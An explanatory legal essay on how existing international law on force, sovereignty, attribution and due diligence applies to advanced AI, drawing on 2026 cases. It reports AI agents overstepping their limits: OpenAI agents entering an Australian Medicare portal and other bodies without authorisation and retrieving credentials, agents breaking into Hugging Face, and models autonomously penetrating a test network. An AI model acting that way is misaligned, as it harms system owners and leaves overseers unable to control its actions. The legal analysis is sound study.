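# Enforcing existing international law on advanced AI

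## What does it mean to say that AI needs enforcement rather than new law?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another and, especially since 1945, in how they treat people. It covers war, trade, the sea, diplomacy and human rights, and almost none of it mentions artificial intelligence. Some international lawyers think the existing rules still cover most of what states and companies might do wrong with advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or the physical world with little human direction. These lawyers think the world lacks the means to detect a breach, hold someone responsible and make the wrongdoer stop. Other lawyers reply that the old rules leave real gaps, or that strong enforcement would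 itself require new law.

### Where international law comes from

States make international law themselves, mostly through treaties and custom, because there is no world parliament to pass it. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Custom forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The resulting rule binds every state except one that objected consistently while the rule was forming. Courts also draw on a smaller set of general principles, such as good faith. Most of this law depends on states' consent, and a government that dislikes a treaty can usually stay out of it.

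International law mostly does not bind companies directly. A treaty typically obliges a state to control the companies under its jurisdiction, which the state does, or fails to do, through its national law. Individuals are directly liable under international law only for a short list of crimes, such as genocide and war crimes.

The UN Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945, is the nearest thing international law has to a constitution. Almost every state is a party, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. It sets out basic duties, such as settling disputes peacefully, and establishes the UN's main bodies. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, debates issues and makes recommendations. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto these decisions.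 The International Court of Justice in The Hague decides legal disputes between states.

None of these bodies works like a police force or an ordinary court. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement, but no state has ever concluded one. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance through a treaty clause or standing declaration, or for that case alone. Nobody can sue a company there. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to the injured state, which may take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to it.

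### Rules, verification, accountability and enforcement

People who say that AI law needs "enforcement" often mean several different tasks. To distinguish them, suppose a ministry in one country instructs an AI agent to corrupt a neighbouring country's electoral roll a week before an election.

The rule is easy to find. Non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself, and choosing a government is the standard example. Verification means checking whether a party is following a rule. Here, someone in the victim state has to notice that the roll has changed, rule out an ordinary software fault, and trace the intrusion back to the ministry, a step lawyers call factual attribution.

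Accountability means identifying who is legally answerable for a breach and obtaining a remedy. For a state to be answerable for an AI agent's conduct, that conduct must meet the legal test for treating it as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Knowing whose computers ran the agent is not enough. A court or negotiation must then produce repair or compensation. Enforcement, in the strict sense, means pressuring or constraining a state or company to obey the rule, through sanctions, countermeasures, or loss of access to something it wants.

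Any one of these can fail while the others work. An intelligence service may know exactly who broke in but have no court that can hear the case. A state may ignore a court's judgment against it. Sanctions may fall on the wrong country because the break-in was traced incorrectly. "Enforcement capacity" is a useful collective term for the staff, technical access, legal powers and leverage that verification, accountability and enforcement need together. The legal powers must themselves come from some law, which complicates the distinction between enforcement and new law.

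### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the case for enforcement over new law runs like this:

1. Existing international rules are technology-neutral, meaning that they apply whatever tool a wrongdoer uses, and they cover the main harms that states and companies could cause with advanced AI.
2. Where those rules fail, they fail because breaches go undetected, because nobody can pin them on a responsible party, or because nothing happens to the party afterwards.
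3. New rules would not cure those failures. They would take years to negotiate and might weaken the standards that already exist.
4. So governments and others should put their effort into enforcement capacity.

A lawyer can test the claim that existing law covers advanced AI by comparing the rules with the cases. The explanation of why rules fail is empirical, so testing it requires a record of breaches and what followed them. The claim about new rules is a forecast about diplomacy, which is hard to check in advance.

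Saying that AI needs enforcement rather than new law also groups together failures that need different remedies. Inspectors and better forensic tools help when breaches go undetected, but they do little when a breach is widely known and a powerful state disregards it.

The argument assumes that effort is scarce, so diplomats who spend five years on a treaty can't spend that time on enforcement. It also assumes that governments can build enforcement capacity without first agreeing new legal powers. If this second assumption is false, the conclusion doesn't follow even if every numbered premise is true, because building the capacity would require making new law. Most of the serious disagreement is about that assumption and about how much the phrase "the main harms" leaves out.

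### Two versions of the case

Few people defend the argument in so bare a form. Dias and Sagoo gave an early and careful version in 2024, in *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay for the legal forum Just Security. They mainly argue that existing international law already applies to AI. They cite the International Court of Justice, which held that the prohibition on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever the technology behind them. Some international rules concern a single technology, such as radio broadcasting, but most are general enough to cover new ones. Dias and Sagoo call extending them this way "evolutionary interpretation", which means reading an old rule in the light of something its drafters never saw.

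Dias and Sagoo cite cyber operations as a precedent. States faced the same question there, and no general treaty on state hacking answered it. Governments published statements of how they thought existing law applied, UN working groups argued over the details, and independent experts wrote the Tallinn Manuals, which apply international law to cyber operations rule by rule. Dias and Sagoo count this as significant progress, and they have a good case on the content of the rules. The precedent is weaker support for their argument as a whole, because states can agree on what a rule means without catching or punishing anyone who breaks it.

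Dias and Sagoo are cautious about a treaty for AI but do not rule one out. They say such a treaty is "not a given" because treaties take time and political will, technology may outpace them, and negotiators seeking consensus may weaken standards that already bind states. They want states to work out what existing law requires before deciding, including whether it leaves vulnerable people unprotected. They also allow for new institutions, perhaps modelled on the bodies that deal with climate change and civil aviation. They acknowledge that international law's enforcement mechanisms are "notoriously scarce" and point to the existing courts, UN bodies, sanctions and countermeasures. They therefore support the premise that existing law already covers AI and share the worry about treaties, but they do not argue that enforcement is the only thing missing.

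The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, applied this reasoning to AI agents. Its policy brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance* (2025), covers international law, non-binding norms and existing channels of accountability, all of which are universal in scope and were not made for AI. Talita Dias wrote the brief, which shares much of its reasoning with the 2024 essay, so the two are weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

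*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a companion article from the Partnership on AI, sets out what existing law requires of states. They may not use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. Arguably, they must also take care over the agents that others develop and deploy on their territory. A state in breach must end the breach and repair the harm, and in principle an international court, the Security Council or other states taking countermeasures can press it to do so.

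The article acknowledges that much of this holds only in principle. There is no central enforcer, and geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Security Council. Companies' human-rights commitments are voluntary, so nobody can enforce them internationally. Agents pose a harder problem than ordinary software because their actions are not directly attributable to a state, and because state responsibility usually arises for harm that someone could have foreseen, whereas an agent may do what nobody foresaw. International accountability for harm that agents cause is therefore also "not a given", and where it does arise, it depends on states and their domestic courts.

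This last concession weakens the argument more than the others do. When the Security Council is paralysed, enforcement fails but the rules remain intact. But if the rules on attribution and foreseeability do not cover an AI agent's unplanned act, there may be no breach to enforce against. The Partnership on AI lists "unclear liability" alongside weak enforcement among the remaining gaps, and unclear liability is at least partly a defect in the rules.

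The Partnership on AI's proposals mostly aim to prevent and detect breaches. It asks governments and companies for testing before and after release, systems that detect failures, limits on what an agent can do, and effective remedies for those affected. It asks the UN to appoint a special rapporteur (an independent expert who investigates and reports) on AI and human rights, and to use its new scientific panel of 40 experts. These measures might expose a breach sooner, but they would not compel an unwilling state to comply. The Partnership does not rule out new law. It describes, without opposing it, an appeal by more than 300 experts and 90 organisations for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and adds that governments should not overlook the tools they already have.

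### The two rival positions

Critics of the claim that existing law already covers AI say that the rules have gaps, and they tend to start with examples from war. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, after AI had picked the targets. He argues that international law governs human decisions and so does not cover a killing in which no human made the decisive choice. He wants rules that reach beyond individual human intent. The Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where he works, describes his aim as closing a "legal enforcement gap" that opens when human control is absent. His remedy for that gap is new law, which shows how easily the two diagnoses can be confused. A similar doubt arises outside war. In *Two nodes of interaction*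 (2026), on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether a state violates another's sovereignty when its defensive AI carries out an intrusion that the people deploying it neither intended nor knew about. If the rule requires intent, the victim state is not helped by the fact that the rule applies to every technology.

Others call the choice a false one, because strong enforcement needs new law. They often compare AI to nuclear technology. A post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the challenge of AI is fundamentally institutional and demands a dedicated body, as nuclear technology once led states to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. In July 2025 China became the first major power to propose such a body formally. The nuclear comparison supports the case for new law because general principles did not give the agency's inspectors access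 to reactors. States founded the agency by treaty and admitted the inspectors under further agreements. Martin and Kelly make a related claim in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that lend themselves to verification and independent audit. If they are right, whoever drafts the constraint should plan the audit at the same time, rather than settle the rules first and look for enforcement later. Those who favour enforcement over new law can still answer that much can be done under national law and voluntary arrangements, but they have to show case by case that existing powers extend that far.

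### What AI can do in late 2026

Recent advances make verification and accountability harder than they were when Dias and Sagoo wrote. The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, the best result the institute had recorded was from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model,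 which completed an attack on a small and weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not mean that any member of the public can do this to a real company.

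Even so, the price matters for law. If a serious intrusion costs a few hundred dollars and needs no skilled team, anyone who gets hold of an unguarded model is a possible suspect, and a government has more trouble showing that another government was behind it. If the model finds its own way in, its operator can also say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody ordered the attack. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside systems, in several incidents that came to light in 2026.

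The length of the tasks that AI can handle is growing too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at the research organisation METR proposed measuring it by a "time horizon", the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which would make a limit on them harder to verify. If the pace measured in 2025 continued, which is not certain, the horizon would double about five times during a three-year treaty negotiation, roughly a 35-fold increase.

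That arithmetic is as much a problem for building enforcement capacity as it seems to be for treaties, because inspectorates and forensic laboratories also take years to set up. The AI Security Institute and its partners spent five months designing and securing the Zero Energy network. The Astra models got through it the first time the institute tried them, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

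## What do the UN Charter and the rules on sovereignty already forbid?

The claim that existing law covers advanced AI rests on the principle of technology neutrality. The main authority for that principle is *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice gave after the General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. The UN Charter names no weapon, and governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The Court held that the Charter's rules on force apply to every weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, interprets this holding as covering AI-enabled weapons, provided they produce the effects those rules require.

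The opinion also shows that judges can agree that a rule applies to a technology and still disagree about what it forbids. The judges agreed unanimously that a nuclear strike must comply with the Charter's rules on force, but they split seven to seven on the law of armed conflict. By the president's casting vote, the Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break that law, but that it could not say whether this was so when a state's survival was at stake.

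### How far states accept this for AI

UN member states affirmed in General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), that international law, including the Charter and human-rights law, applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States and the United Kingdom were among the 22 sponsors of the draft in October 2024. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that it was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

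The resolution is not binding, but a vote of that size is good evidence of what states believe the law to be. Its cautious wording, that international law "applies to matters governed by it", leaves open what those matters are. The preamble excludes civilian AI, so for models that companies sell to the public, lawyers have to argue from the general principle and from what states have said about cyber operations. Antonio Coco, in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), describes neutrality as the consensus among states and adds that it does not by itself resolve the problems unpredictable machines create.

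The UN has since moved on to discussing what the rules mean in practice. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report of the same title summarised states' views. Informal exchanges followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Privacy International published its recommendations to them in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026). In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) count the recent UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. Informal talks cannot create obligations, but governments can use them to state on record how they interpret the existing rules, and such statements help shape customary international law.

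### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Force here means armed force, and Buchan explains that whether an act counts as force depends on its effects. Death, injury and physical destruction count beyond dispute, whether they result from a missile or from AI software that attacks air traffic control and makes aircraft crash.

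Governments disagree about lesser effects. A growing number would include a cyber operation that disables computer systems or deletes data, if the result is comparable to that of a conventional attack. Norway has gone further and said digital sabotage of a state's banking system may qualify. Buchan thinks this stretches a rule against violence too far. Scholars also dispute whether very minor harm counts.

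Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself with force if an armed attack occurs. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, on American support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, identified by their "scale and effects". A state that suffers unlawful force below that threshold may take countermeasures, but these must not involve force.

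*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) cites the "scale and effects" passage as authority for judging AI operations by their consequences and foreseeability instead of the attacker's intention. The passage is weaker support than Marques suggests, because the Court was distinguishing an attack by armed bands from a mere frontier incident, and intention was not the issue. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court also gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed mines specifically at the United States.

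### Non-intervention and sovereignty

Most hostile operations between states fall well short of force. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, they still breach the rule of non-intervention if they use coercion and concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The Court called coercion the essence of the wrong but never fully defined it. In 2019 the Dutch government told its parliament that coercion in essence means compelling a state to do, or not do, something against its will, but that the precise definition was not yet settled.

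Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, adds that an operation is coercive only if it goes beyond influencing a state's choice and removes an option, so that a reasonable state in the same position would no longer consider that option viable. The attacker's purpose also matters. If a state uses ransomware to lock up another country's only international port for money, it commits extortion but doesn't coerce the country on any policy. If it does the same to force the country to use the attacker's logistics network, it coerces the country on trade policy, which the country is free to decide.

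A state can violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its territory and governmental functions, without coercion. Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, one of the two bases for a breach is infringement of the target's territorial integrity. Physical damage or injury clearly qualifies if it is more than trivial. According to Schmitt, who edited the manual, the prevailing view also includes a permanent loss of function, or damage that forces the victim to repair or replace equipment. His example is a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the replacement of hard drives. He found no consensus on less severe effects.

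The second basis is interfering with or usurping a function that belongs only to governments, such as collecting taxes, holding elections or enforcing the law. This basis requires no damage. If one country's police send an AI agent into servers abroad to collect evidence without the other state's permission, they usurp that state's authority even if the agent damages nothing.

### Is sovereignty a rule at all?

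The United Kingdom says that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, called sovereignty fundamental to the international system but denied that it created a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On that view, a state that enters another's networks without coercing it or using force breaches no rule of sovereignty, whatever data it finds or copies.

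Schmitt found no other state that had publicly taken the same position by 2020. France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland had taken the opposite position, as had NATO in its doctrine on cyber operations, to which the United Kingdom entered a reservation. The British government repeated its view in 2021 and 2022 (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). The United States has avoided committing to either position.

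The states that accept the rule disagree about what breaches it. France and the 55 members of the African Union count any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory as a breach. Japan and most Western states require damage, loss of function or interference with a governmental function. Kurosaki attributes the split to states' differing interests. A broad rule protects a state's own networks but also makes its spying and sabotage abroad unlawful, so states with few offensive capabilities lose little by accepting one.

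*Cyber espionage and public international law* (2024) argues well for the African Union's reading. The general rule on sovereignty has traditionally not required harm, so anyone who says that cyber espionage breaches it only when it causes harm has to show that states changed the rule for cyber espionage. Kurosaki finds no such change in states' official statements. Major powers routinely break into foreign networks, but he argues from another part of *Nicaragua* that breaches do not weaken a custom when the responsible state denies the conduct instead of claiming a right to it, and China and Russia have usually denied theirs. He also cautions that a majority of states cannot make custom by outvoting the rest. The better view is that sovereignty is a binding rule with a disputed threshold, but the dissenting state is one of the most capable in cyber operations.

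The disagreement matters for AI companies too. Van Benthem, writing on EJIL: Talk!, notes that the United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and asks whether such a label affects other states' obligations. The two bases in Rule 4 suggest that a government cannot expand those obligations through the label alone. However, if a data centre runs the tax system, an attack that stops tax collection interferes with a governmental function, and the designation is useful evidence of what the centre does.

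The label would help a private laboratory less. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the learned numerical values that make it work, the laboratory's systems keep running and nobody has forced the government to do anything. Kurosaki concludes that neither the effects-based version of sovereignty nor the British reliance on non-intervention covers such a theft. Poisoning the training data, so that the model learns hidden malicious behaviour, is nearly as hard to bring under either rule, because the damage may not show for months or years. Researchers found that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. The British government treats data centres as critical, but its legal position therefore leaves them exposed to two of the most likely attacks.

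### A state's AI disables a power grid and people die

Suppose a state's armed forces use an AI agent to shut down a neighbour's power grid in winter. Patients die in hospitals, and other people die in unheated homes. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so the law attributes the operation to the state regardless of how the agent worked.

The operation is a use of force if it caused the deaths in the legal sense. A blackout kills indirectly, and states define the required causal link differently. The United States asks whether the harm results "proximately" from the operation. Australia and New Zealand count effects that the attacking state intended or could reasonably have expected. Deaths in a long winter blackout meet either test. The attack also violates sovereignty, and it is unlawful intervention if the attacker wanted to force a change of policy.

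The neighbour's right to respond with force depends on whether this was an armed attack. Hundreds of deaths across a country would very probably qualify, but one death during an hour-long local outage might not. No international court has applied the test to a cyber operation. The use of AI does not change the analysis, because the attacker gave the order and got the result it wanted.

### A state runs an AI influence campaign during an election

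Suppose a foreign intelligence service runs thousands of AI-generated personas in the weeks before an election. The personas argue with voters in the local language and spread false stories about one candidate. This is not a use of force, but it easily meets the first part of the non-intervention test because elections are a matter for each state to decide.

The second part, coercion, is harder to establish. Schmitt calls election disinformation "noxious" but not necessarily coercive, because voters can still decide whom to vote for. Altering vote counts or disabling voting machines is coercive because it takes that choice away. An agent that phones voters to say their polling station has moved falls between the two. A voter who goes to the wrong place loses the vote just as if someone had deleted it, so by Schmitt's reasoning such calls are probably coercive if made on a large scale.

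AI makes lies easier to produce and tailor to each voter, but the coercion test was not designed to measure that. The test depends on whether voters could still choose, and a voter persuaded by AI-generated lies has still made a choice. Some lawyers may argue that manipulation can become so effective that the choice is no longer free. That would be a new reading of *Nicaragua* with awkward results, since governments have long broadcast propaganda to each other's citizens.

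Interfering with how another state runs an election may also violate its sovereignty. If an autonomous system found and disrupted the computers of one candidate's campaign, Schmitt would regard that as interference with the conduct of the election, even if it did no lasting damage. False messages about when and where to vote are similar, because they interfere with how the government runs the poll. False stories about a candidate are less similar. A state that only tried to persuade voters would probably not violate the Charter or the rules on sovereignty, however dishonestly it did so.

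### A defensive agent enters foreign systems without its operators' knowledge

Van Benthem asks about the last case, a state's defensive AI that intrudes abroad without being asked to. She raises it after a series of incidents at companies. In one, reported in late September 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

An AI agent that a government agency deploys is the agency's tool, and international law attributes an agency's conduct to the state even when officials exceed their instructions. Schmitt says that autonomy may complicate factual attribution but does not change the legal test. The Partnership on AI's concern that agents' actions are not directly attributable to states therefore applies mainly to agents that private parties run. For those agents, a state owes its neighbours due diligence, which means taking reasonable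 steps against serious harm from activity it controls or hosts.

Whether an unintended intrusion is a breach depends on which rule the victim invokes. The International Law Commission, the UN body that restated the law of state responsibility in 2001, said that there is no general requirement of intent and that each rule sets its own standard. Non-intervention implies an intention to coerce, so an accidental intrusion does not breach it. On Schmitt's reading, a state breaches sovereignty if its agent causes qualifying damage, even if nobody intended it. Otherwise the victim would have no right to reparation for someone else's mistake. Schmitt acknowledges that human-rights law and the law of armed conflict sometimes excuse an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, and that states have not settled whether this excuse extends to sovereignty. He expects states to reject that extension as AI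 becomes common.

Lawyers are more divided about whether a state breaches Article 2(4)'s ban on force if the agent malfunctions and wrecks a foreign hospital's systems. Most writers on the subject hold that a state breaches the article only if it meant to use force, and usually only if it meant to use force against that particular victim. Buchan argues that intention is irrelevant. He cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from an outdated map. China said that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia said that it violated the Charter, but neither cited Article 2(4), so the example gives his argument only limited support. Recent national statements on cyber operations are better evidence, because none makes intent a condition of the breach, although the United States lists it as a factor.

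Even on Buchan's view, foreseeability matters, because a state is responsible only for effects that it legally caused. An agent's unforeseeable act might therefore fall outside the ban on the use of force but still violate sovereignty as Schmitt understands it. Marques argues that a state which deploys AI without adequate testing or supervision should answer for predictable failures. After the incidents of 2026, a government can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into outside systems.

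States and experts disagree on whether the agent violated sovereignty if it only looked around and left. The African Union and France would call that a breach. Most of the Tallinn experts would not, unless the agent interfered with a governmental function, and the British government does not recognise the sovereignty rule. A defensive purpose would not by itself make the intrusion lawful. A countermeasure is lawful only against a state that has broken international law, so it would not excuse entry into the systems of an uninvolved third country. Necessity might excuse it, but only if the intrusion was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm the other country's essential interests.

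The deliberate attack on the grid is therefore unlawful on any serious reading of the Charter, and tampering with an election count is unlawful intervention even on the British view. The legality of the influence campaign and the stray agent is uncertain because states dispute what counts as coercion, how much harm violates sovereignty and whether force must be intentional. Most states already accept the underlying rules and disagree about how far they reach. The United Kingdom is the exception, because it holds that no rule on sovereignty covers an intrusion that neither coerces nor amounts to force.

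## What must a state do about AI companies and agents on its territory?

Private companies build most advanced AI. If a company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry's computers, the victim state can hold another state responsible only by showing that the company's conduct counts as that state's own or that the state failed in its duty of due diligence.

### When a company's conduct counts as a state's own

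The International Law Commission set out the tests for attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts largely treat as customary international law. Four of these tests matter for AI companies.

Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and courts. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the United Kingdom would be responsible if an agent strayed into a foreign network during one of the institute's tests. If a private laboratory ran the same test on the same model, its government would not be responsible for the intrusion under this article.

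Article 5 covers bodies outside government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gave the example of private firms that guard prisons. The article would cover a company whose agent decides visa applications under a statute, but only for those decisions.

Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua*, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States, which lacked "effective control" of the operations in question. The Court kept that test in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. A government contract, subsidy or shareholding alone therefore does not make the state responsible for a laboratory's conduct. If a state's intelligence service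 hires a laboratory to penetrate a foreign network, however, the state is responsible for the operation. It is probably also responsible for an agent that exceeds its instructions, if the excess was incidental to the job.

Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own, which takes more than silence or sympathy. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini declared that they would keep holding it. The Court ruled in 1980 that this approval made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

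AI companies usually fall outside all four articles because they test and sell models for their own purposes. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary on the Australian case discussed below, describes a model hacking a government "of its own volition". Attribution depends on how the model's deployer was connected to a state, so that description doesn't affect it.

The Tehran judgment also shows that when an attack cannot be attributed to a state, the victim can still claim that the state failed to protect it. The Court found that Iran had broken the law even before Khomeini spoke, when the attack was still private, because its authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy.

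### How courts built the duty of due diligence

A state's duty of due diligence concerns its own conduct. If it took reasonable steps to prevent anyone on its territory from harming a neighbour, it has not broken the rule, even if the harm happened anyway.

The usual starting point is *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also ordered detailed emission limits and monitoring for the smelter. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already accepted liability by treaty and the arbitrators borrowed much of their reasoning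 from disputes between American states.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) set out the general rule that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had known of the minefield and warned nobody. The Court let Britain prove that knowledge by inference, since a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state, though Albania's control of the territory was not enough alone. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, so the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing.

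*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill in Uruguay, on a river that Uruguay shares with Argentina. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and monitor private operators. The state must also assess the impact of an industrial activity beforehand if it may do significant harm across a border.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and said explicitly that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, even though the emissions remain the companies' conduct. The same reasoning would suit AI developers well, but the opinion concerns the environment, as do *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills*. Of the four decisions, only *Corfu Channel* is not about pollution.

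Together, the cases yield a test with four elements. There must be a risk of serious harm to another state. The host state must have known of the risk, or should have known of it, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. It must have had the capacity to act, and it must have failed to take measures that a reasonable government with that knowledge and capacity would have taken.

### Does the duty apply in cyberspace?

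Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union have said it does. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not persuaded. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has not publicly accepted a binding duty.

The sceptics rely on a report that UN government experts agreed in 2015. One of its voluntary norms is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The British government reasons that states would not have called the duty voluntary if it were already law. Others reply that *Corfu Channel* states a general rule, which covers computers unless states have agreed to exempt them. The experts said in a later report that the voluntary norms do not replace states' existing obligations.

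The reply is the better argument, but it establishes less than its supporters tend to want. *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to act on what a state already knows. A duty to find out more comes from *Pulp Mills* and the environmental cases. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 endorses due diligence for cyber operations, but even so, most of its experts rejected a duty to monitor networks. Governments have a legitimate reason to resist such a duty, because a state that must watch all traffic leaving its territory needs a very large surveillance system. Inspecting a few AI laboratories would be far less intrusive, but states did not have that option in mind when they took their positions.

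Australia's published position is that a state aware of an *internationally wrongful act* coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. A private company's accidental intrusion is not, strictly, an internationally wrongful act, because no state committed it. The Tallinn experts avoided this problem by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. For an unintended intrusion that causes no damage, the answer depends on whether such an intrusion violates sovereignty, which is unsettled.

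### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

While testing an unreleased experimental model in June 2026, OpenAI asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

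The entry took place on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament are consistent with that. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email.

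Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York on 23 September. He said the agent had reached public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that he described the portal as a public-facing site holding non-sensitive information and said no personal information was believed to be involved. OpenAI's spokesperson said the information involved included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

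Smalley and Greig (2026) wrote in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the portal contained private information, and the subheading of Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* refers to health care records. Neither OpenAI nor the prime minister has said that the agent reached any such data.

OpenAI's account changed on one point. In the September email, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. In its later public statement, it said the model had retrieved some, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that compares the published accounts. Bot Mutiny also reports that the news site The Record examined old versions of the portal and suggested that the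 agent may have used access the portal gave to any guest. That analysis predates OpenAI's fuller statement and does not address everything in it. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not settle the point.

The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies: a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not specify its threshold for disclosure, but says the institute's case did not meet it because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see.

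### The other incidents of 2026

The Australian case came to light because of a more serious one. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, and then began the review of past tests that uncovered the Australian activity.

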